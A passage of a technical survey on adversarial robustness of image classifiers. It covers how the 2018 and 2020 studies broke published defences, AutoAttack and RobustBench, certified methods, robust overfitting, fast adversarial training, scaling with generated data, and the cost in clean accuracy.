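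| Defence | Dataset | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the 2018 attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans pictures with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cropping, compressing or rebuilding the picture | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
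| PGD training | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |

Only two of the nine defences did not rely on obfuscated gradients. One was cascade adversarial training, which trains mostly on one-step examples for speed and adds stored examples from a stronger attack on an earlier network. Its designers had tested it properly and reported only 16 percent accuracy at an ε of 0.015, where PGD training keeps over 70 percent.

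The other was PGD training. The attacks fooled it on many images, but on no more than Mądry and colleagues had already reported, and their evaluation had included every check on the list of symptoms. The design also helps, because PGD training changes only the weights, so an attacker faces an ordinary network with nothing added that could break the gradient. Training on many-step attacks from random starts probably also makes masking harder to learn, because the gradients would have to point a whole search in the wrong direction rather than a single step, but this is unproven.

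Athalye and colleagues noted two limitations of PGD training. Other researchers had found it difficult to apply at ImageNet scale, and training only on ℓ∞ examples gave limited protection against other kinds of change.

### Thirteen defences that had tried to test themselves

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs after seeing the complete defence. By 2020 most researchers accepted that a defence needed to be tested against such attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested this way had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by the time they wrote. They picked thirteen defences from three leading conferences to cover a range of strategies, and circumvented every one.

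Many of the defences lost nearly all their accuracy. An ensemble that used error-correcting codes fell from 57 percent accuracy to under 5 percent. Another ensemble, trained to make its members disagree in useful ways, fell from 48 percent to 0. A k-winners-take-all network, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, was combined with adversarial training and fell from 50 percent to 0.16 percent.

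Tramèr and colleagues broke the second of these ensembles without a new technique. They started from the designers' own PGD test, which had stopped too early, after ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48 to 26 percent. Using 50 steps lowered it to 20 percent, 250 steps to 10 percent, and three runs per image to 7 percent. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted picture and moves back towards the original along the decision boundary, reduced accuracy to zero.

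The paper on the error-correcting ensemble reported nearly 40 percent accuracy at an ε of 0.5. This was a symptom of gradient masking, because an attacker with that budget can turn any picture uniformly grey. The paper instead presented the graph as evidence against masking. The accuracy was due to a redundant logarithm in the code, which made the gradients numerically unstable, and removing it made the attack possible.

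One of the thirteen defences was meant for sparse attacks. It compressed images of handwritten digits to remove altered pixels, and had a claimed accuracy of over 75 percent against changes to 55 pixels. An attack that computed gradients through the compression step needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels to cause a misclassification, about the same as on an undefended network.

Several defences weakened adversarial training when combined with it. ME-Net, for example, deletes random pixels and reconstructs them. The accuracy of its adversarially trained version fell from 50 percent to 32, while the same type of network with adversarial training alone keeps over 40 percent. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the inner attack, which searches for adversarial examples during training. If the added component makes that search fail, the network never learns to resist such examples.

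This study used PGD training as a baseline, not as one of its thirteen targets, so it did not test PGD training again. Aleksander Mądry, one of the study's four authors, had helped develop PGD training. His involvement is less of a concern because the team released its code and the designers of all but one of the targeted defences acknowledged that the attacks worked.

### AutoAttack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, nevertheless built an automatic test, AutoAttack, which has no settings to tune. They proposed it as the minimum that any new defence should pass, which is compatible with wanting an adaptive attack as well. It combines four attacks:

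- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy. This is PGD with momentum and a step size that starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step and returns to the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled.
- Auto-PGD on a second loss, the difference of logits ratio, aimed in turn at each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary towards each of those nine classes. It succeeds if that change is within the budget.
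- Square Attack, a black-box attack that changes square regions of the picture at random and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries. It uses no gradients, so masking them does not stop it.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. In RobustBench's version, each attack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break, which saves time.

The second loss deals with a form of masking that comes from arithmetic. Suppose the logits are 500, 300 and 100 and the first class is correct. The runner-up's probability is then about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use. The computer rounds it to zero, and the gradient of cross-entropy becomes exactly zero. The difference of logits ratio avoids this:

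DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class. The example gives −200/400 = −0.5, and dividing every logit by 100 leaves the result unchanged. The value becomes positive only when a wrong class has a higher logit than the correct one. The targeted version puts the target's logit in the numerator and adjusts the denominator slightly.

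Croce and Hein compared the new step-size rule with the best version of ordinary PGD on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With cross-entropy loss, the new rule lowered average robust accuracy only from 54.8 to 54.0 percent. Using the new loss as well lowered it to 48.5 percent, so most of the improvement in the attack came from the loss.

The full evaluation covered more than 50 models from 35 papers. Among the 49 models that involved no randomness, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one, where the difference was 0.03 points. The median drop in the main table was about 4 points, but the drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8.

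In Croce and Hein's tests, the original PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 47.04 to 44.04 percent. One defence with a published accuracy of 66.9 percent fell to 26.9. Croce and Hein noted that the most robust models they tested were variations on adversarial training, and that several supposed improvements on the original network were significantly weaker than it.

No single attack in the ensemble would have been enough. On one network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.48 percent, while the targeted version with the new loss reduced it to zero. The complete ensemble can also miss many adversarial examples. On a k-winners-take-all network with a published accuracy of 52.4 percent, it left 18.5 percent, while the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for that defence left almost none. On ME-Net with adversarial training, the ensemble was stronger, reducing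 accuracy to 26.3 percent compared with 32 percent for their attack. The two teams may not have tested identical networks, but these results show that a tailored attack is not always stronger.

### The rules of the leaderboard

RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues admit a classifier only if it meets three conditions, which closely match the causes of masking:

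- Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero. Otherwise testers have to rely on weaker gradient-free attacks or build a special one.
- It is deterministic. A random classifier can give different answers to the same picture, which makes even the definition of robust accuracy less clear.
- It does not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies a picture, since computing a gradient through that process is very difficult or expensive.

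The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves rather than relying on submitted scores. The software flags results that may be unreliable. Anyone may submit a stronger attack, and the leaderboard then shows, next to the AutoAttack figure, the lowest accuracy found so far. It also marks models trained on extra data, which gives them a clear advantage.

A PGD-trained network meets all three conditions without modification, but many competing defences do not, so they cannot be included in the leaderboard. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction may bias the leaderboard. They accepted it because no standard test had proved reliable for the excluded types of defence, and they promised to lift it if one appeared.

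### Certified training and randomised smoothing

Certified training produces networks with provable robustness. A common proof method calculates the range of values each unit in the network can take when every pixel may change by up to ε. If the correct class still scores highest under the worst combination of values in these ranges, no attack within that limit, known or unknown, can make the network misclassify the image.

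The calculated ranges are often too wide. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, then x − x is always 0, but a calculation that treats the two terms separately gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. These errors build up from layer to layer, so training has to favour networks whose ranges stay narrow, which restricts what they can learn. Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets.

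The result was reversed on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where the most robust model in their tests had been trained for certification. It kept 93.96 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at an ε of 0.3. Its proven lower bound was 93.32 percent, so its true robust accuracy is known to within a percentage point. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 88.50 percent.

Randomised smoothing, which works with large networks, adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the top class wins with probability at least p, where p is above one half, no change with an ℓ2 length below σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed radius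 is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58, slightly more than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

The classifier has to estimate p by sampling, so certifying a large radius takes many noisy copies. If all of 100,000 copies get the same answer, p is at least 0.99993 at 99.9 percent confidence, which gives a radius of about 0.95. Covering every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would take an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. With the same number of copies, σ would have to be at least 0.46, nearly half the full brightness range. The network's clean accuracy would suffer because it would have to recognise pictures through that much noise.

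An adaptive attack cannot succeed within a smoothed classifier's certified radius, apart from a small chance of sampling error. Smoothing gives no guarantee beyond that radius. RobustBench excludes smoothed classifiers because they are random, so their absence from its rankings is not evidence that they lack robustness.

*QShield* (Azimi, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) still lists adversarial training and a few provable methods, including randomised smoothing, as the most consistently effective defences. This judgement comes from a review of earlier work, not a new test.

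### Cleaning or rejecting suspicious pictures

Purification tries to remove the attacker's change before classification. It can be added to an existing classifier, but it offers no guarantee by itself. PixelDefend, in the table above, searched for the most natural-looking picture near the input and classified that. Athalye and colleagues found that adding PixelDefend to a PGD-trained network gave no extra robustness.

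They also examined Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with the closest picture that a generative model can produce. The generative model could produce adversarial examples, so even a perfect search for the closest picture would not have removed them. In practice, their attack succeeded only 45 percent of the time, because the search was imperfect and disturbed the adversarial examples. This protection depends on the search being imperfect and could disappear as the search improves.

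Newer purifiers use diffusion models, which add noise to the picture and then remove it in many small steps. This is meant to remove the attacker's change along with the noise. Each classification then needs many passes through a large network, so the purifier is very deep as well as random. These are two of the properties that misled attacks in 2018. A high reported accuracy therefore means little unless the attack averaged over the noise and obtained a useful gradient through all the steps. The 2018 results concern other generative models, so they are a reason to doubt the accuracy reported for diffusion purifiers, but they do not show how robust these purifiers are.

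Detection methods leave the classifier unchanged and try to reject altered pictures. They also reject some harmless ones, and they have a poor record against adaptive attacks. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in 2017, and *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) introduced another attack designed to evade detection.

One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke shows why detectors fail. It added noise to a picture and rejected the picture if the logits shifted in an unusual way, and its designers claimed that it detected 71.4 percent of attacks. It could detect ordinary PGD because the network classifies the resulting pictures with abnormal confidence, but an attacker can change the attack to avoid this. Tramèr and colleagues took an unaltered picture of another class and used PGD to make the attacked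 picture produce the same logits. Detection fell to 17 percent, and to zero once they averaged over the noise.

A detector built from adversarially trained networks, one per class, held up better. One version kept 37 percent robust accuracy, down from a reported 55 percent, at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Tramèr and colleagues had initially expected the detector to resist their attacks, but it too ended up less robust than a network given ordinary PGD training.

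### Merit, convenience and habit

The best reason for PGD training's status is that it has withstood attacks better than other defences. By 2020 researchers had attacked the original networks far more than most other defences, and the networks' published accuracy under attack had fallen by about 3 points. Nobody has proved that it can't fall further.

Convenience was another important reason. PGD training needs only an attack and a training loop, and it adds no computation when the trained network classifies an image. Researchers can change the network or the perturbation budget without redesigning the method, provided that the attack still finds strong adversarial examples. They can also build on the method. Wang and colleagues, for example, train the network normally before starting adversarial training, and report that this reduces the computation needed for training by 8 to 25 percent.

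RobustBench then reinforced PGD training's position as the standard defence. Croce and colleagues released more than 80 trained models with the benchmark, so anyone with a new attack or application could start from them. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standard benchmark in the field.

PGD training probably owes some of its popularity to a leaderboard that suits it, and the leaderboard suits it partly because so many researchers use it. A good smoothed classifier can't appear in the rankings at all, and Croce and colleagues themselves worried that some attacks had become too closely fitted to a few well-known robust networks. But the order of events counts against this as the main explanation. Most of the rival defences failed in 2018 and 2020, before or just as the leaderboard appeared, and they failed on the threat models that their own designers had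 chosen.

The objection that few real attackers respect an ℓ∞ limit is harder to answer. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop or rotate it, and none of the studies above tested whether PGD training stops this. The studies support a narrower conclusion, that PGD training gives real but partial protection when the attacker must stay within a small, stated limit. PGD training is a sound reference point for research because of this, and because most alternatives without a proof gave less protection than claimed.

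Recent papers still treat PGD training as the reference. Wang and colleagues call it "a de facto standard", but list the computation it requires and its loss of clean accuracy as reasons to improve it. Durgule describes PGD as a standard tool for evaluating robustness. Both remarks come from introductions, where papers repeat conventions, so they are better evidence that PGD is widely used than that it works well.

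The older lessons about testing still apply to new defences. Azimi and colleagues combine a classical network with a simulated quantum circuit, and they count the much longer computing time needed to produce adversarial examples as an additional layer of defence. Athalye and colleagues had rejected that reasoning in 2018, arguing that a defence is not more robust just because it takes ten times as long to attack. The eight attacks that Azimi and colleagues name are all standard ones, and thirteen earlier defences had already shown that surviving standard attacks can be weak evidence of robustness.

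## Overfitting, cheaper training, and what more data and larger models add

The network at the end of a full PGD training run is usually not the most robust one from that run. In ordinary training, a network can fit its training pictures almost perfectly while its accuracy on test pictures holds steady or still improves a little. Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that robustness on test pictures instead tends to fall late in adversarial training, and called this effect robust overfitting.

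In a standard schedule, training makes 200 passes over the data (epochs) and divides the learning rate by 10 at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test pictures climbs slowly at first and jumps just after the first cut. Within a few epochs it starts to fall, and it continues to fall while robust accuracy on the training pictures rises. Wu, Xia and Wang measured this drop on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020). A small ResNet had about 53 percent accuracy under 20-step PGD at its best point and about 44 percent at the end of training.

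A drop of that size can swamp the differences between training methods. Rice and colleagues concluded that stopping PGD training at the right moment matched nearly all the gains that other researchers had claimed for new algorithms. The scores on RobustBench fit this. PGD training with early stopping has 53.42 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, and TRADES, a loss that adds to the clean loss a weighted penalty for predictions that change under attack, has 53.08. (The comparison is loose, because the early-stopped network is twice as wide.)

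### Catching it, and smoothing the weights

Clean accuracy tends to keep improving while robustness falls, so detecting the fall requires attacking images that the network does not train on. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, describe a typical routine that sets aside 1,024 training images, attacks them with 40-step PGD after every epoch, and keeps the network that does best. With 1,024 images and an accuracy near 50 percent, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so this routine can easily detect a fall of nine points but cannot reliably separate two neighbouring epochs. Choosing the epoch on the test images instead would inflate the reported score.

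Weight averaging is a second remedy. The trainer keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses that average for testing. With a decay of 0.995, each update sets the average to 0.995 times its old value plus 0.005 times the current weights, so it mostly reflects the last 200 updates. At 2,048 images per batch, that is about eight epochs of CIFAR-10. Averaging takes almost no extra computation and smooths out changes in the weights from one batch to the next.

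In the usual version, the average doesn't affect training. In *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) continue training from the average instead. After each epoch, they replace the weights with λ times the weights from before the epoch plus (1 − λ) times the new ones. If a weight went from 1.0 to 1.4 during the epoch and λ is 0.9, the next epoch starts from 1.04. They raise λ as training goes on, to stabilize the network early and limit overfitting later.

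Liu and colleagues were motivated by the fact that robustness also swings up and down early in training. They reproduced this with a tiny network trained to separate two concentric rings of points, where robustness dropped suddenly during epoch 27 as the boundary between the classes moved. With interpolation, the boundary moved less. They also offer a theorem, but it shows only that predictions stay close to those of the previous epoch when λ is close to 1, so the case for the method has to rest on its experiments. The same would be true of the predictions under any method that barely changes the weights, including a very low learning rate, which they reject because it slows convergence and brings on overfitting later.

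Adversarial weight perturbation, the method of Wu, Xia and Wang, attacks the weights as well as the pictures. It works as follows for each batch:

1. Alter the pictures with PGD.
2. Shift the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss on those pictures, limiting the shift in each layer to a small fraction of the layer's size.
3. Compute the weight gradient at the shifted weights.
4. Undo the shift and apply that gradient to the original weights.

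This favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. The small ResNet reached about 55 percent accuracy under PGD and still had nearly all of it at the end of training. On RobustBench, a network trained this way has 56.17 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, almost 3 points more than the wider early-stopped network. Step 2 needs one extra forward and backward pass, so with ten attack steps each update takes 12 passes instead of 11.

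Nobody has fully explained robust overfitting, but it looks like memorisation of the training images, and more data weakens it. Wu, Song and colleagues trained on 50 million generated images without early stopping and tested the final network.

### Free and one-step training

Most of the computation in PGD training goes to the attack. A backward pass that computes the input gradient can also compute the weight gradient with little extra work, but PGD training ignores the weight gradient until the final step. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2019) use both gradients. They repeat each batch several times, for example eight, and on every repeat they update the weights and the attack from the same backward pass. They cut the number of epochs by the same factor, so the total computation is close to that of ordinary training. They reported that this was 7 to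 30 times faster than other strong methods.

The attack always lags slightly behind the network, because the weights change after every step. The loss of robustness is modest. On RobustBench, the network trained this way has 41.47 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.04 percent for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which has the same architecture. *You Only Propagate Once* (2019) instead saves computation by making most attack steps using only the first layer of the network and rarely recomputing the gradient through the rest. Its network has 44.83 percent accuracy, so the shortcut did not reduce robustness in this comparison.

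Wong, Rice and Kolter cut training time further in *Fast is better than free* (2020) by returning to the one-step attack that earlier researchers had abandoned. They started from a random point in the budget, took one gradient-sign step of 10/255 and clipped the perturbation to 8/255. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to about 45 percent accuracy under PGD in 6 minutes, compared with 10 hours for free training. Taking one attack step instead of seven requires only four times fewer passes through the network than PGD training. Much of the remaining speedup came from a short learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, which also speed up PGD training.

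Their network has 43.21 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, nearly as much as the original PGD-trained network, though it is a ResNet-18 and much smaller. On ImageNet at 4/255, Croce and colleagues' list gives 26.24 percent for one-step training and 29.22 percent for a PGD-trained network of the same type.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can collapse suddenly. Accuracy under the one-step attack jumps and accuracy under PGD falls to around zero, often within a single epoch. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. It has little in common with robust overfitting, which is gradual and affects only unseen pictures. In catastrophic overfitting, the network loses its robustness to PGD even on its training pictures because, like the early FGSM-trained networks, it has distorted the loss so that the one-step attack fails. Larger perturbation budgets and longer training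 make the collapse more likely.

The training log looks excellent during this collapse, so the only reliable check is a multi-step attack. An epoch of one-step training on CIFAR-10 processes about 100,000 images forwards and backwards, and a 20-step attack on 512 images adds about 10,000. Running the attack once per epoch adds 10 percent to the training time, and the trainer can go back to the last good checkpoint when PGD accuracy collapses. Wong and colleagues used a check of this kind to stop training early. That saves the network but leaves it with little training if the collapse comes early.

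GradAlign tries to prevent the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced it in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), after finding that the input gradients within a picture's budget stop agreeing with each other when the collapse happens. GradAlign adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = λ · (1 − cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)))

Here η is random noise within the budget, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and cos is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. If the gradients are (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the penalty is 0.04λ. If the second gradient is (4, −3) instead, the two are at right angles and the penalty is λ. Keeping the gradients aligned keeps the loss close to linear within the budget, which makes a single step a good attack. But the penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which uses up much of the time that one-step training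 saves.

De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs less compute, N-FGSM, in *Make Some Noise* (2022). It adds stronger noise before the step, typically up to twice ε, and does not clip the result back to the budget. With a budget of 8/255, noise might raise a pixel value by 10 levels and the sign step by another 8, so the network trains on a change of 18 levels. De Jorge and colleagues reported robustness equal to or better than GradAlign's with about a third of the compute. Why N-FGSM works is less clear than why GradAlign does. One plausible explanation is that the training points are so spread out that the network can no longer distort the loss around one predictable distance.

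These remedies make one-step training safe enough to use against dense perturbations, but they do not make it the best option for a final model. GradAlign's network on RobustBench has 43.93 percent, while later and more expensive methods brought a ResNet-18 to 52.48 percent without extra data. (Against few-pixel attacks, one-step training is harder still to keep from collapsing.)

### Recent attempts to save time

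Work from 2025 mostly keeps the multi-step attack but uses it less often. Ye and colleagues attack only a quarter of each batch, choosing images near the decision boundary, and their results depend heavily on that choice. Choosing the images at random instead lowered accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 40.3 to 30.2 percent. Choosing images whose weight gradients pointed the same way as the batch average gave 32.2 percent, little better than random selection. Ye and colleagues report no AutoAttack scores, so it is still unknown whether the boundary rule keeps its advantage under a stronger test.

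Wang and colleagues save 8 to 25 percent of the computation by training normally first, and the saving follows almost directly from how long that phase lasts. An ordinary epoch takes one eleventh as much computation as an epoch with ten attack steps, so replacing 9 percent of the epochs saves about 8 percent, and replacing 28 percent saves about 25 percent. Robustness does not suffer, which still needs explaining.

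Their theoretical explanation does not account for robust overfitting, in which risk under attack rises towards the end of training. It bounds the final risk by the average over all training rounds, which holds only if the last round is no worse than average. They are more cautious about curriculum training, a related idea that starts with weak attacks and strengthens them. In their tests, it often improved clean accuracy but had no consistent advantage in final robustness.

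### More pictures, real and generated

More training images have improved robustness more than most changes to the method. WideResNet-70-16, a network with 70 layers and 16 times the usual width, reached 57.14 percent accuracy under AutoAttack in 2020 when trained on CIFAR-10 alone. It reached 65.87 percent with extra real images and, by 2023, 70.69 percent with generated ones. The training recipe also improved over those years, so not all of the gain came from the data.

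The extra pictures do not need human labels. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) took 500,000 images from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from, labeled them with an ordinary classifier, and ran adversarial training on these and CIFAR-10 together. Some of the labels were wrong, but much of what the network has to learn is to give the same answer for every change within the budget, and it can still learn that from a picture with a doubtful label. Their network reached 59.53 percent.

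Later work replaced the collected images with the output of generative models. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used 100 million images from a diffusion model trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. With these, a ResNet-18 reached 58.50 percent robust accuracy, compared with 57.14 percent for the much larger WideResNet-70-16 trained on the original images. The generated images help because they include so many plausible variations that a classifier cannot easily memorise them, even though they add no new facts about cats or trucks.

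The quality of the generated images matters as well as their number. WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.38 percent robust accuracy with those 100 million images and 67.31 percent with 20 million from the newer generator in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). Clean accuracy rose from 87.50 to 92.44 percent.

Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images in each batch while training a vision transformer, a network that cuts the picture into small patches and learns how they relate to each other:

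| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Under 40-step PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

The paper recommends 90 percent generated images. Earlier work preferred 80 percent for WideResNets, which it cites as a sign that transformers need more data. The top results are too close to support that, since 80 percent gave 73.5. The first and last rows are more informative. Without generated images, the transformer did poorly even on unaltered pictures. Training only on generated images worked about as well as any mixture, so the real photographs matter only because the generator learned from them.

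### Larger networks and transformers

Using a larger model helps less than adding data. With the same 100 million generated images, going from WideResNet-28-10 (36 million weights) to WideResNet-70-16 (267 million weights) raised accuracy against AutoAttack from 63.38 to 66.10 percent.

For the same training time, a smaller network trained for more epochs can be slightly more robust than a larger one. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer with 85 million weights for 6,000 epochs and one with 302 million for 2,000, which took about equally long at the speeds they report. The smaller network had 72.52 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, and the larger had 72.17 percent. Their best result came from training the larger network for 10,000 epochs, which gave 95.76 percent clean accuracy and 74.97 percent under AutoAttack. If an epoch means 50,000 images, that run took around 43 hours on a TPU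 v4-256, a cluster of Google's AI chips.

They also checked whether the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, explained the gain over WideResNets. The transformer needed a newer optimiser called Lion, since it reached only 75.06 percent clean accuracy with the traditional choice, stochastic gradient descent. Switching a WideResNet to Lion changed its robust accuracy by 0.1 points, so the optimiser does not explain the transformer's advantage. The headline gain of 3.9 points still somewhat overstates the improvement, because its baseline is the 2023 record. The gain over the best WideResNet of 2024 is 1.26 points, though the transformer achieved it with fewer and poorer generated images.

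### Scaling laws and a possible ceiling

That 2024 network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, in which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tried to predict how far this can go. They trained many networks, varied the size, the number of training images and the quality of the generator, and fitted a formula to the results. Scaling laws of this kind usually look like this:

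loss ≈ E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated by the fit. The second term shrinks as the network grows and the third shrinks as the data grows, both ever more slowly, while E stays the same. If a were 0.3, for example, doubling the network would remove only 19 percent of the second term. For any fixed amount of computation, there is a best way to divide it between a larger network and more training.

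Bartoldson and colleagues found that earlier record holders were far from that best division, with networks too large for the amount of training they got. Their own compute-efficient network beat the previous record with 20 percent less computation in training and 70 percent less at inference. The second figure is plausible because the size of a WideResNet grows roughly with its depth times the square of its width, which makes their WideResNet-82-8 about 71 percent smaller than a WideResNet-70-16. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 71.59 percent. Their largest network, trained with 300 million generated images, reaches 73.71 percent.

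The fit also predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90 percent, and that reaching that level by scale alone would take an impractical amount of computation. To help interpret this limit, the researchers showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that people would also level off near 90 percent, because some of the attacked images no longer matched their labels. Contrary to the usual assumption, a change of 8/255 can therefore alter the subject of some CIFAR-10 pictures, which are tiny and often blurry to begin with, and a network marked wrong on such a picture may be right.

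The human study was small, and the ceiling is an extrapolation well beyond any network trained so far. The fit's constants come from one family of networks and a few generators. The transformer result from 2025 suggests that a different architecture can do better with worse data, so the ceiling may be easier to reach than the fit implies. But if the ceiling is even roughly right, 100 percent on this benchmark should be impossible.

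### The best results so far

The table gives landmarks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All figures are RobustBench's except those in the last row, which Wu and colleagues measured themselves.

| Year | Training | Network | Extra images | Clean | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | PGD training | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
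| 2019 | With machine-labelled images | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network | WideResNet-70-16 | Real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | With generated images | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | Better generator | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Scaling-law study | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |
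| 2025 | Vision transformer | ViT-L/2 | 50 million generated | 95.76% | 74.97% |

In April 2026 the 2024 network was still first on RobustBench, which did not list the transformer. Progress without extra images has been slower. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, 2023) traces it from 44.04 percent to 57.20 with better training, 60.07 with data augmentation (random edits to the training pictures) and 61.10 with a redesigned network.

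One RobustBench score, from MeanSparse, looks higher than all of these. MeanSparse adds an operation to a finished network that suppresses small deviations of its internal signals from their average. It raised the 2024 network's AutoAttack accuracy from 73.71 to 75.28 percent, but an attack that used an approximate gradient for the new operation lowered it to 73.10, below the score of the original network. The same thing happened with a 2023 network, whose accuracy rose from 71.07 to 72.08 percent with MeanSparse and then fell to 68.94. A 2021 defence that attached a differential-equation layer to a network with 66.56 percent accuracy first scored 71.28 percent and then fell to 64.20. In each case the addition had mostly made the standard attack less effective, as in earlier cases of gradient masking.

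For ImageNet at 4/255, Croce and colleagues had these results by early 2025:

| Year | Network | Clean | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | ResNet-50 | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-50-2 | 68.46% | 38.14% |
| 2022 | XCiT-L12 (transformer) | 73.76% | 47.60% |
| 2023 | ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem | 77.00% | 57.70% |
| 2023 | Swin-L (transformer) | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| 2023 | Swin-L with masked-image pretraining | 78.62% | 59.68% |

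The last two rows are effectively tied. They differ by 0.12 points, which is six of the 5,000 images Croce and colleagues use to evaluate ImageNet networks. Their list does not record what data the networks were pretrained on, and some of the gains may come from that data.

Architecture explains only part of the rise. Swin-B, a smaller relative of Swin-L, rose from 38.30 percent in 2022 to 56.16 percent a year later with a different training recipe. Singh, Croce and Hein, who trained the ConvNeXt network in the table, replaced the layer that cuts the picture into patches with a short stack of convolutions. This change also improved robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, although the networks were trained only against ℓ∞ attacks.

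## What robustness costs in clean accuracy

PGD training usually lowers a network's accuracy on unaltered pictures. Published networks differ in size, data and training recipe, so a fair comparison uses a matched pair, meaning the same architecture trained twice on the same pictures, once normally and once with PGD. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports such pairs on CIFAR-10 at several budgets. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) includes a pair for a wide ResNet. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports pairs on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and on Restricted ImageNet, which merges similar ImageNet classes into broad ones such as "dog". *DARD* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports more recent pairs.

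| Source | Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, PGD training | Loss in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tsipras and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 92.20% | 79.57% | 12.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 95.29% | 85.49% | 9.8 |
| Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 93.81% | 83.51% | 10.3 |
| Zou and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 93.49% | 81.33% | 12.2 |
| Zou and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 75.01% | 58.59% | 16.4 |
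| Yang and colleagues | SVHN | 95.85% | 91.68% | 4.2 |
| Yang and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet | 93.47% | 90.33% | 3.1 |

A loss of 12 points on CIFAR-10 nearly triples the number of mistakes on clean pictures. The loss for the Restricted ImageNet pair was much smaller, but the budget was only 0.005, a little more than 1/255. The loss rises sharply with the budget. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues on CIFAR-10, it was 2.6 points at 2/255, 5.7 at 4/255 and 12.6 at 8/255.

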